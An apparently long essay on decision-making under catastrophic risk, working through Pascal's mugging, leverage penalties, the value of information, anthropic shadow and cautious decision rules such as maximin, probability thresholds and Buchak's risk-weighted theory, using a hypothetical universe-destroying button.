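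The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised the same problem with even smaller numbers. Physicists published no probability that it would create a dangerous black hole, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a major safety analysis, gave a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure this small can only be the risk assuming the safety argument is sound, because the chance that the argument contains an undiscovered mistake is far higher.

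Ord and colleagues thought the LHC analysis was much stronger than a single argument. Its first argument is that black holes would evaporate almost immediately, and it gives separate reasons why they would be harmless even if they didn't. But suppose the whole case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and we were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume this without an argument.

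The probability of disaster if the safety case fails is the least certain part of the calculation, and it could easily be much lower than 0.15%. A flawed proof may still have a true conclusion, and a mistake in the LHC analysis would not by itself give us much reason to expect a black hole to swallow the Earth. The formula can't supply this probability, but it does show that somebody needs to estimate it as well as check the safety case.

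### Should larger claims start out less probable?

Another approach is to assign lower prior probabilities to claims with larger stakes. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of being able to affect a huge number of people should fall in proportion to that number. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*.

Hanson justifies the penalty by counting people. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N is the decider, so somebody who knows nothing else about their place in the world should put their chance of being that person at about 1/N. Without this argument, the penalty might look like an excuse to lower a probability because we dislike the decision it leads to.

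The expected number of lives at stake is then 1/N × N = 1, so a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Evidence can still raise this expected number. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky, which is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger has the powers they claim. The expected number of lives rises to at least a billion, so paying five dollars becomes worthwhile, no matter how large N is.

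The victim pays while still believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying. If N is a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), no observation could overcome a prior of 1/N, because hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. Yudkowsky calls someone who dismisses the evidence for this reason a "Pascal's muggle". In his story, the muggle keeps the five dollars while the sky is splitting open. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly, but the muggle rejects them because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people.

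To apply Hanson's proposal, suppose the prior probability that a button is lethal is 1/V, or one in a million in the standing example. When the warning light is on, the expected loss is then about 1,000. If V is a billion, the prior is a thousand times lower and the expected loss is still about 1,000.

If the prior falls with the square of V, the same light leaves an expected loss of only 0.001 when V is a million, and a millionth when V is a billion. Stronger evidence could make up for this, but only to a point. If there is a one in a trillion chance that a harmless button would give the same readings because of a malfunction, no readings can have a likelihood ratio above a trillion. The expected loss is then at most a trillion divided by V. Once V exceeds a trillion, this prior leads the person to press the button whatever the readings show, which is the same mistake the variance rule makes.

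Hanson's milder penalty causes no such trouble for stakes the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that it depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of these humans would be around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, about as much information as the results of 226 coin tosses, and a glance around the room supplies far more.

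One reader wondered whether the penalty would apply to bystanders. The person at the button has extraordinary influence and an engineer watching through a window has none, yet it would be strange for them to draw different conclusions from the same warning light. The best answer is probably that very few people ever stand next to such a button, so the engineer should start with a similarly low probability.

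The penalty is also incomplete, because claims about N people, N + 1 people and so on would each add about 1 to the expected value, and the total would grow without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses. He also thinks that someone who sees the sky open should reconsider whether their prior was reasonable, as well as updating it. He admits that this is not a precise rule and describes the whole problem as wide open.

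The 50% in the standing example already takes all the evidence into account, so none of this is a reason to reduce it. Applying a leverage penalty to it would count the prior twice.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

Yudkowsky advises giving up arguments from tiny probabilities, but he still allows arguments from medium-sized ones. He thinks people alive today should expect to find plenty of reasonably likely ways to affect an enormous future. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". But people can claim a medium-sized probability without good evidence for it.

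In December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", which is used to defend longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to the distant future. Many arguments for longtermism rely on a "time of perils", in which the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and then stay very low. When critics say that this is implausible and poorly supported, some longtermists reply that even a small chance that it is true is enough. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, for instance, had written that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation.

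Thorstad objected that anyone can invent a story with high stakes. He imagined a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and was willing to give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless stories about the future compete with one another, and they can't all be true, so most must be extremely improbable. A strong version of the time of perils also requires that the risk of extinction this century is perhaps 10–20%, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad saw no reason to start with a probability anywhere near 1% for this combination of claims.

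He added that repeating this move quickly lowers the combined probability. If an argument depends on six doubtful claims, and each has a 1% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is one in a trillion.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. The 1% was an illustration, and his point was that it is a mistake to decide that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false and then calculate as if it were certainly false, because this leaves out the part of the calculation that may matter most. He also denied that sceptics may treat their own low prior as the default until somebody refutes it. Another participant in the discussion thought the comparison with carols was unfair, because the time of perils is a much less specific story, people have given arguments for it, and humans have an obvious reason to try to bring about a safer future.

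A critic of Chappell used gravity to show how a modest guess can go wrong. The force of gravity varies with distance to the power of −2. If some seven-year-olds guess −20 or −200, and we give each of these wrong answers a weight of just 3.3%, the average becomes about −9. Giving every suggestion a few per cent lets the most extreme ones determine the answer, though it may feel humble.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic. Even if a warning that the button has a 50% risk is only 1% likely to be sound, pressing still has an expected value of about −5,000. Thorstad is right that we need a reason to choose 1% rather than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a probability so low that the warning wouldn't affect the decision. For the time of perils, this is a substantial disagreement about history, technology and human motives that expected value calculations can't resolve.

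### Telling a warning from a mugging

A mugger can claim a large probability as easily as a large reward. Suppose a stranger says, without giving a reason, that the button has a 50% chance of destroying the universe. If strangers say this equally often about lethal and harmless buttons, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the listener should keep their prior probability of destruction. The warning light deserves attention because it rarely comes on for harmless buttons.

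A warning is therefore credible if it leaves a substantial risk after we allow for the ways it could be wrong. It can be credible even if it is probably unsound, since a 10% chance of being sound was enough to leave a 5% risk. In a mugging, the remaining risk is so small that only the enormous stakes make it seem important.

It also helps to check whether the stated probability depends on evidence or on the size of the danger. An engineer who finds a fault in the button's wiring should report the same chance of an explosion whether it would destroy a shed or the universe. The muggers in Russell's story instead answer every doubt by raising the reward. If someone argues for taking a danger seriously mainly by claiming that it is bigger, we learn very little about whether it will happen.

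Finally, a warning should give us some reason to think that one option is more dangerous than the other. Critics worried that Ord and colleagues had proved too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. This reply fails against Yudkowsky's mugger, but with a loss of only 1,000,000 the two probabilities don't need to be exactly equal. A difference of less than one in a million is too small to outweigh one good deed, and it is hard to believe that dropping a pencil makes even that much difference. A 5% risk from the button is 50,000 times larger than one in a million, so someone can consistently refuse to press it and still be willing to drop pencils.

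## How much is it worth to find out more before acting?

Someone who doubts a warning can often check it before deciding. Checking takes time or money, so they need to know how much it is worth. The value of information is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing now. Without the barometer, the family planning a picnic would go, because the picnic has an expected value of 0.2. With it, they stay at home on the 24% of days when it falls, because going would then have an expected value of −1. They do better by 1 on those days, so reading the barometer is worth 0.24.

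Tomasik notes in *Expected value of information* (2007) that people often describe the value of information as the change in expected value from before to after learning, which can be misleading. When the barometer falls, the family's expected value drops from 0.2 to 0, but by staying home they avoid a picnic worth −1. If they would have gone whatever the barometer showed, reading it would have been worth nothing.

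### Learning the truth about the button

The person at the button should decline, which is worth 0. Suppose they can first learn for certain whether pressing would destroy the universe. With probability p they learn that it would, and decline as before. With probability 1 − p they learn that it wouldn't, so they press and gain b. The information is therefore worth (1 − p)b, which is half a good deed in the running example.

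The information is worth this little, even with the universe at stake, because declining already keeps the universe safe. Finding out more adds only a chance to do the good deed as well.

If the risk is below the break-even probability, the person would press anyway. The information is then worth pV, the expected loss that it allows them to avoid. In general, it is worth the smaller of (1 − p)b and pV:

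| Probability of destruction | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | just under 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Learning more about the button is worth most at the break-even probability, where the choice is hardest, and it is never worth more than b. Someone who is free to decline should therefore give up at most one good deed to learn about the button, even if the universe is worth a trillion good deeds.

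The same information is worth far more to someone who would otherwise press, such as a follower of the naive variance-weighting rule who scores the gain and the loss separately. There is a 50% chance that it would stop them from destroying the universe, so by expected value it is worth 500,000. But under their own rule the possible loss counts for only 0.000002, so they would give up at most that much to find out. They could get almost all of the benefit without the information by declining to press.

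If a coin toss will decide the outcome and nobody has tossed the coin yet, research can't reveal how it will land. If the coin is already lying under a cup, lifting the cup is worth half the benefit of acting, because there is a 50% chance it will show that acting is safe. If a button's risk of destroying the universe is either 10% or 90%, finding out which is worth nothing, because even 10% is too high to justify pressing it.

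### Tests that can be wrong

If the button is as likely to be lethal as harmless, pressing it becomes acceptable only after evidence that favours safety by about a million to one, because the possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is 1,000,000. Suppose an inspector is right 20 times out of 21, whether the button is lethal or harmless. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 20 and cuts the risk from 50% to about 5%, but pressing still has an expected value of about −48,000. Someone who maximises expected value should decline after either report, so the inspection is worth nothing to them. It is worth about 476,000 to someone who would otherwise press but would follow the inspector's advice.

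An inspection that can't change a decision may still make a person's beliefs more accurate. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) treats this epistemic value separately from the practical value calculated here.

Weak evidence can also add up. If twenty independent tests all favour safety, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 1,048,576. That is just enough to justify pressing, though nineteen such results would not be.

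The value of the series depends on how often a harmless button passes it. If each test is right two times in three, a harmless button will get twenty favourable results only about once in 3,300 attempts, and the series is worth about 0.000007. A test that harmless buttons always pass and lethal buttons pass half the time would be better. Passing would still have a likelihood ratio of 2, but a single failure would prove the button is lethal.

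| Number of tests | Chance that a lethal button passes them all | Value of the series |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 in 524,288 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.02 |
| 22 | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.38 |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 0.49 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.4995 |

Anyone who valued these tests one at a time would conclude that each was worthless and never start. In a series of 25, a lethal button fails after two tests on average, while a harmless one passes all 25. The overall average is 13.5 tests, so the series is worth running if each test uses up less than about 0.036 units, or two minutes if the good deed takes an hour.

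This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that the testing equipment is broken and passes every button, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 100,000, so the series is worthless no matter how long it is.

The warning light does much better. It comes on for every lethal button, so a button with its light off is certainly harmless. When one button in 1,000 is lethal, a person who can't see the light should decline, and looking at it is worth 0.998, compared with 0.999 for perfect information. Looking is worthwhile because the light is usually off, and the person can then press safely. A lit light is strong evidence of danger, but it doesn't change the decision of someone who was going to decline anyway.

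### When declining is impossible

If a person must press one of two buttons, exactly one of which is lethal, guessing has an expected value of −499,999.5. Knowing which button is harmless guarantees a gain of 1, so perfect information is worth about 500,000.

A test that is right 60% of the time raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%, so it is worth about 100,000. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and it would be worthless to someone who could decline. Here, each percentage point of accuracy above 50% is worth 10,000. A test that is right only 40% of the time is just as valuable, since the person can do the opposite of what its result indicates. Under the naive variance-weighting rule, if we score each option as a whole, either test is worth about a third of a millionth of a unit.

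Many decisions fall between these two cases, because doing nothing is also somewhat dangerous. Suppose that declining leaves a 1% risk of destruction from another cause, and that pressing the button would remove this risk if the button is harmless. The gain from pressing a harmless button is then about 10,000 instead of 1. Perfect information is worth about 5,000, and evidence of about 100 to 1 in favour of safety is enough to justify pressing. How much to spend on research therefore depends heavily on how bad doing nothing would be.

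### Can free information do harm?

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why, on one view of probability, we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in 1967 by proving that a person who maximises expected value can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

Let e stand for a possible result of looking. If the person chooses now, they have to pick one act for all the results, so the best they can expect is

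max over acts of Σ P(e) × EU(act | e),

where Σ means adding up over the possible results and EU(act | e) is the act's expected value given the result e. If they look before choosing, they can pick the best act for each result, and they can expect

Σ P(e) × max over acts of EU(act | e).

If finding out more does no harm in itself, the expected value of choosing afterward can't be lower than that of choosing now, because whatever the decision-maker learns, they can still choose the act they would have chosen without the information. It is higher if some possible result would lead them to a better act.

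Free information can still turn out badly. Suppose someone who would have pressed the left of the two buttons uses the test that is right 60% of the time. There is a 30% chance that the left button is lethal and the test saves them, and a 20% chance that the left button is harmless and the test leads them to press the lethal one. The test is worth about 100,000 because the first outcome is ten percentage points more likely than the second.

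Two others proved this before Good. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, did so in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and the statistician L. J. Savage gave a proof in 1954. Graves extended the result to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989). For example, a person might see the warning light through fog and become 80% sure that it is on.

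The theorem needs conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim "clearly false". Looking must involve no loss and must not affect how well the available acts turn out. An inspection that might set off the button fails both conditions. In the standing example, even perfect information isn't worth having if getting it has more than a one in two million chance of destroying the universe. The theorem also assumes ordinary expected value, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise probabilities.

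### The value of waiting

Information may also arrive later without any effort to get it, but a person who has already done something irreversible can't use it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this problem using the example of developing a natural area. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. If they expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, they have an extra reason to preserve the land for now, even if they are neutral about risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

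The extra reason can favor waiting even when pressing looks worthwhile. If the button has a one in two million chance of being lethal, pressing it now has an expected value of about 0.5, which is better than never pressing it. But suppose that an inspection next year will show for certain whether it is lethal, and that the delay reduces the value of the good deed to 0.9. Waiting then has an expected value of about 0.9, so the person should wait.

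At even odds, waiting for the same inspection is worth 0.45, and the right decision changes from refusing to waiting. But the person gains nothing by waiting if next year's inspection can't provide evidence stronger than 100,000 to 1.

For most decisions, trying something is a good way to learn about it. A diner who has a bad meal at a new restaurant can eat elsewhere the next day. But if pressing the button destroys the universe, nobody will be left to learn from it, so evidence about its safety has to come from other sources.

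### Is it reassuring that nothing has happened yet?

One possible source is the past. Perhaps people have already pressed the button many times and the universe is still here.

Even taken at face value, a run of harmless presses is weak evidence that the next press is safe enough. Suppose a person initially considers every risk per press from 0 to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next press will destroy the universe after n harmless ones is 1/(n + 2). After ten presses, this is one in 12. After 1,000, it is about one in 1,000, so the expected loss is still about 1,000. Another press would be worthwhile only after around a million harmless ones.

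Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would kill all observers or prevent them from evolving. We estimate the risks of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often they have happened, but no one would exist to record the worst ones. Tegmark and Bostrom had already made this point about the destruction of the Earth.

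*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a simple model. Suppose 50 of 100 planets suffer a catastrophe, and observers evolve on only five of those but on all of the other 50. Of the 55 planets with observers, only five, or 9%, have had a catastrophe, so observers who relied on these histories would put the risk at 9% instead of 50%. The model's "anthropic overconfidence parameter" measures the size of this error, here a factor of 5.5. If observers evolved on only one in 1,000 of the planets that had a catastrophe, the factor would be about 500.

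In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this makes straightforward estimates misleading, and there is a good argument on his side. Imagine 1,024 planets with harmless buttons and 1,024 where each press has a 50% chance of destroying the planet. After ten presses on each, all the harmless planets remain but only about one of the dangerous ones does. None of the survivors has seen a disaster on their own planet, and almost all of them live on harmless planets. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that their own button is harmless. The observers in the model with 100 planets go wrong because they count only the catastrophes in their histories and overlook that they would probably not exist if catastrophes were common.

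The disagreement is largely about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence. Someone who takes their existence for granted learns nothing from a record without catastrophes, because they could not have found any other kind. That would be an odd attitude for a person who had stood beside the button through all ten presses, since beforehand they would have thought survival about 1,000 times more likely if the button was harmless. It is harder to say what to think about catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from evolving.

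Data on past impacts don't settle the question. A large enough recent impact would have prevented us from evolving, so if there is an anthropic shadow, large recent craters should be unusually scarce. In the online discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a commenter replotted the data used by Ćirković and colleagues and found even less sign of a shadow than their graph showed. The commenter also worried that Ćirković and colleagues' analysis depended on two data points. This check was informal, and the commenter had already redrawn the plots twice to correct errors. There are also so few large impacts that a missing one is difficult to detect.

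### Is it worth checking a very high estimate?

Karnofsky complains in the GiveWell essay that people who take estimates literally have too little reason to check them. He imagines people trying to control the weather because they estimate that this would do far more good than any other use of their resources. Someone suggests that they have no power over the weather. A proper investigation would be expensive and would take money from the project with the enormous estimated value. Karnofsky objects that scepticism matters most when people value one action far above the others on thin evidence.

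In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that investigating can itself have a high expected value, because it may reveal a better use for the money. Another gave an example in which spending a million dollars on a project seems vastly better than any alternative, and investigating it would cost $100,000. Investigating then appears to sacrifice a tenth of the project's enormous benefit, and if the estimated benefit is high enough, even a $10 investigation looks too expensive. The first commenter insisted that expected value discourages investigation exactly as often as it should, and blamed any problem on the naive estimate. The second agreed about expected value itself, but not about figures that people calculate from rough guesses and then treat as expected values.

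Suppose a weather project has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does none. The next best use of the money would do 1 unit of good, and a conclusive investigation of the project would cost a tenth of the budget. Funding the project without investigating has an expected value of 100 units. Investigating first, then spending the rest of the budget on the better option, has an expected value of about 91. If the 10% estimate is correct, it is better to skip the investigation, because finding out that the project is useless would only free the money for something worth 1 unit.

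But if the 10% is a wild guess and the evidence really supports one in 1,000, the project's expected value is only 1, the same as the alternative's. Checking first is worth about 1.8, almost twice as much as funding either without checking. An inflated estimate therefore makes a poor project look excellent and an investigation that could expose the mistake look like a waste of money.

Karnofsky also worried that charities would have no reason to be open about their work if donors looked only at the highest estimate. A charity could claim to run a very cost-effective programme and keep quiet about how badly it was doing. Another commenter pointed out that above-average charities tend to publish evidence of their success, so silence is evidence against a charity. For instance, if half of all charities are good, and 90% of the good ones publish their results but only 30% of the bad ones do,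 a silent charity has a 12.5% chance of being good. A donor who accounts for this will penalise secrecy without needing a separate rule against it.

Karnofsky wanted his adjustment to encourage people to investigate. The naive variance-weighting rule discourages investigation by someone who is about to press the button, because the higher the stakes, the less they would give up to learn whether the button is lethal.

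## Which cautious decision rules handle the case?

A person who maximises expected value will not press the button, but they will also hand their wallet to Bostrom's mugger and play Cowen's double-or-nothing game. Many people want a more cautious rule. It is easy to invent one that gives the right answer about the button, so we should test each rule on several cases.

The first case is the standing example. The second is Bostrom's version of the original mugging, in which Pascal can give up a wallet worth 1 for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸. In the third, someone must press one of two buttons. One has a 50% chance of destroying the universe and the other has a 40% chance, and either yields a gain of 1 if the universe survives. The fourth is one round of double or nothing at Cowen's odds, 51% to 49%. The person should clearly decline in the first case and choose the 40% risk in the third. Most people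 would also keep the wallet, but people disagree about double or nothing.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

Under maximin, a person chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Pressing the button could lose 1,000,000 and declining loses nothing, so they should decline. By the same rule, Pascal should keep his wallet and nobody should play double or nothing. But the buttons with 50% and 40% risks have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the safer one.

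We could break ties by choosing the option with the lower probability of the worst outcome. This handles the two buttons, but as with an infinite loss, no benefit could then justify any risk of destroying the universe. Maximin also does badly against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens a loss. If five dollars would certainly prevent the threatened deaths, the victim has to pay, however absurd the threat.

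The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue for his principles of justice, but he didn't think it was usually a rational rule. According to *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024), he thought it was rational when the person choosing can't say how probable the outcomes are, one option's worst outcome is acceptable while the other's is intolerable, and nobody can reverse the choice later. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. Such principles forbid risking a catastrophe that we could avoid by giving up relatively little. Gardiner limited his to "realistic outcomes", and Hopster notes that other supporters set similar plausibility requirements, including an "anti-paranoia requirement". These limits exclude the threat made by Yudkowsky's mugger.

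The button meets all of Rawls's conditions except ignorance of the probabilities. It would be strange if learning that the risk was 50% made pressing the button more acceptable, so a precautionary principle should still rule out pressing it. The principle doesn't help us choose between the two buttons, because neither avoids the catastrophe. In double or nothing, what it recommends depends on whether giving up a second Earth is a small loss, which is what people already disagree about.

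Steigleder and his co-authors think these principles fail for climate change. The philosopher Henry Shue had argued that we must cut emissions ambitiously because delay risks catastrophe and the cost of acting is acceptable. They reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working decarbonised energy system would look like, and that building one may also carry catastrophic risks. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) generalises the objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids everything.

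This is a serious problem for governments, but not for the person at the button, who can decline at almost no risk. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says that maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows that it is attractive under four conditions. The button meets the first, which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. But he points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend eliminating the worst case anyway, so we don't need maximin to reach the right answer.

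### The pill experiment

Some people seem to follow maximin when their own death is at stake. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports an experiment that began in February 1998 with an email asking members of a French research centre in quantitative economics to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive a million francs, or about €152,000. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused to take a pill.

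If a euro is always worth the same to a person, refusing this offer means valuing their own life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output at the time. Chanel and Chichilnisky doubted that the subjects had misunderstood such a small probability, because 84% of them had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. They thought those who refused had probably focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability.

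The centre's members answered the same question again in January 2009, and 77 out of 120 refused. Of the 57 people who took part both times, 12 changed from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had a child in the meantime. One person who changed to yes explained that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards.

The experiment is limited because the offer was hypothetical, the subjects were unpaid and all came from one research centre, and the question mentioned only one probability. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, say that some subjects would have refused however unlikely death was, but the original paper reports no question that tested this. A few subjects said the reward was too small, which suggests that they would have accepted a one in a billion risk of death for more money.

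Refusing at one in a billion is also compatible with expected utility, a version of expected value in which extra money can matter less as someone gets richer. Blasco and Chichilnisky find a utility function for which a person who values their life at $7 million would be indifferent about taking the pill. A similar function values a coin toss between $100 and $200 at almost exactly $150, so it doesn't imply absurd caution about small bets. But someone who maximises expected utility and wants the money must accept once the risk of death is small enough, because taking the pill is then almost the same as receiving free money.

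Chichilnisky's alternative adds a term that gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. With finitely many options, it works roughly like a weighted average of expected utility and the worst outcome. If the worst outcome gets a weight of 10%, the button scores 0.9 × (−499,999.5) + 0.1 × (−1,000,000), or about −550,000, and the button with a 40% risk scores about −460,000. Double or nothing scores 0.918 times the present value of everything, so the person should decline. Pascal still hands over his wallet, because losing it is the worst that can happen to him.

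Under this rule, even a one in a trillion risk of destroying the universe subtracts 100,000 units from an action's value if the alternative is perfectly safe. But if declining also has some tiny chance of ending the universe, both options have the same worst outcome, so the extra terms cancel and the person compares only expected values. The rule is therefore much more cautious if one option has no risk, which nobody can establish outside a thought experiment.

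### Limiting the probability of catastrophe

We could instead set a limit on the probability of destroying the universe, such as one in a million. We would rule out any option above the limit and choose the one with the highest expected value from the rest. If every option were above the limit, we would choose the one least likely to destroy the universe. Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of this kind, three in a million, for the first atomic bomb test.

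This rule gives sensible answers about the button and the forced choice, and it forbids double or nothing. It doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger's offer involves no catastrophe and has a high expected value.

The limit is arbitrary, and a tiny difference in risk can completely change the decision. Buchak (2019) notes in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that threshold principles commonly have this problem. If the universe already faces an unavoidable risk of two in a million, every option is above the limit, and the person must reduce the risk as far as possible, whatever else they must give up. The limit also has to cover all of the person's acts taken together, because a million separate acts, each with a one in a million chance of destroying the universe, have a 63% chance of destroying it between them.

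### Subtracting a penalty for variance

Investors often prefer a steady return to an unpredictable one. A simple way to express this preference is to score an option as its expected value minus a penalty weight times its variance. With a weight of 1, the button scores about −2.5 × 10¹¹, so the person should decline. They should also keep the wallet and refuse to play double or nothing.

But a button that is certain to destroy the universe has no variance and scores only −1,000,000, so this rule ranks certain destruction far above a 50% chance of it. The naive variance-weighting rule instead makes a probable catastrophe look almost harmless.

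The rule does choose a 40% risk over a 50% risk, but mainly because the variance falls from 2.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.4 × 10¹¹. It also chooses a 60% risk over a 50% risk, because the variance at 60% is about 2.4 × 10¹¹ too.

A smaller penalty fixes this example. If the weight is below about one in a million, certain destruction never scores better than a chance of survival. But suppose someone with a weight of one in a million is offered a free lottery ticket that has a one in a million chance of winning 2,000,000 units. Its expected value is 2 and the penalty is about 4, so under this rule they should turn it down, even though the ticket can't harm them.

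### Limiting value

If there is an upper limit on value, Pascal's mugger can't win simply by promising more. Suppose everything now has a total value of 1,000,000, and the utility of a total T is

T/(T + 1,000,000).

This is 0 if the universe ends, 0.5 now and 2/3 if everything doubles. It never reaches 1.

Pressing the button has an expected utility of about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for declining. A 40% risk has an expected utility of 0.3, so it is better than a 50% risk. Double or nothing has an expected utility of 0.51 × 2/3 = 0.34, which is still below 0.5, so the person should decline. The mugger's reward can add at most 0.5 to utility, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ after multiplying by its probability. Losing the wallet lowers utility by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than that, so Pascal should keep it.

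This formula does well partly because we chose it. Someone whose limit is 1,000 times the present value of everything would play nine rounds of double or nothing. A limit also makes reliable offers look as bad as muggings. In Karnofsky's example, a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives would be worth almost nothing once N was far beyond the limit. He thinks a limit on utility may be appropriate, but he doesn't want to rely on one alone.

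Putting a lower limit on utility is riskier. Chanel and Chichilnisky cite an argument that catastrophes may then play no role in a decision. This needn't happen with the button, because at even odds the person will still decline if losing the universe outweighs one good deed.

### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak argues that two people can agree about how good and how probable every outcome is and still reasonably make different choices, because they have different attitudes to risk. In her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With two outcomes, the value of an option is

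worse + r(p) × (better − worse),

where p is now the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives the better outcome less weight.

Buchak's example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a probability of 99%, success as a musician is worth 10 and has a probability of 10%, and failure at either is worth 0. Music school has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. A cautious student who squares the probability of success values law school at 0.98 and music school at 0.1. This student would choose law even if success as a musician were worth 90.

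Squaring the probabilities makes the button worth −1,000,000 + 0.5² × 1,000,001, or about −750,000. The button with a 40% risk is worth about −640,000, so this rule ranks them correctly. Double or nothing is worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 times the present value of everything, so the person should decline. They would play if winning quadrupled the value of everything. Unlike maximin, the theory allows a large enough gain to justify a risk, and Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it ignores possible gains.

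Under this theory, the mugger can still succeed by promising a larger reward. Squaring a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gives 10⁻³², so a reward of 10¹⁸ is no longer tempting, but one of 10³³ is. Threats work better on a cautious person than on a risk-neutral one. If the chance of avoiding a loss is 1 − q, squaring it gives about 1 − 2q when q is small. The loss therefore gets about twice its normal weight, which gives the victim of Yudkowsky's mugger even more reason to pay.

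Pressing the button also risks other people's lives. Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts aren't working. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

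Buchak's main application is climate policy. In a simplified example, unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but gives up the benefit. The expected value is −25 without limits and −100 with them, so someone who is neutral about risk should not limit emissions. With squared probabilities, the values are about −524 and −199, so limiting emissions is better. Buchak thinks we should assume that future people would want at least this much caution, because we can't ask them. The same reasoning counts strongly against taking a double-or-nothing gamble with everyone's future.

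One drawback is that free information can be worth less than nothing. Suppose a light is green one time in ten and red otherwise. A bet has a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1 if the light is green, and always loses 1 if it is red. Someone who squares probabilities and sees a green light will value the bet at −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62 and take it. Before looking, however, a plan to bet only if the light is green has a 9% chance of winning 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1, so they value it at −1 + 0.99² + 0.09², or about −0.012. They would therefore pay a little to avoid looking.

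Good's theorem, that free information is never worth refusing, doesn't cover Buchak's rule. So a cautious person who follows the rule might turn down a free inspection of the button, knowing that a favourable report would tempt them to accept the remaining risk.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended such a rule in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. If the threshold is one in a million, Pascal can ignore the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ probability and keep his wallet. The button's 50% probability is far above the threshold, so the person uses ordinary expected value and declines.

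People who ignore probabilities below some threshold also use ordinary expected value for double or nothing, so they play. If they consider each round separately, they never face a probability small enough to ignore, and they never stop. If they plan the whole series in advance, they stop after 20 rounds, when the chance of survival is about one in 700,000, because another round would take it below the threshold.

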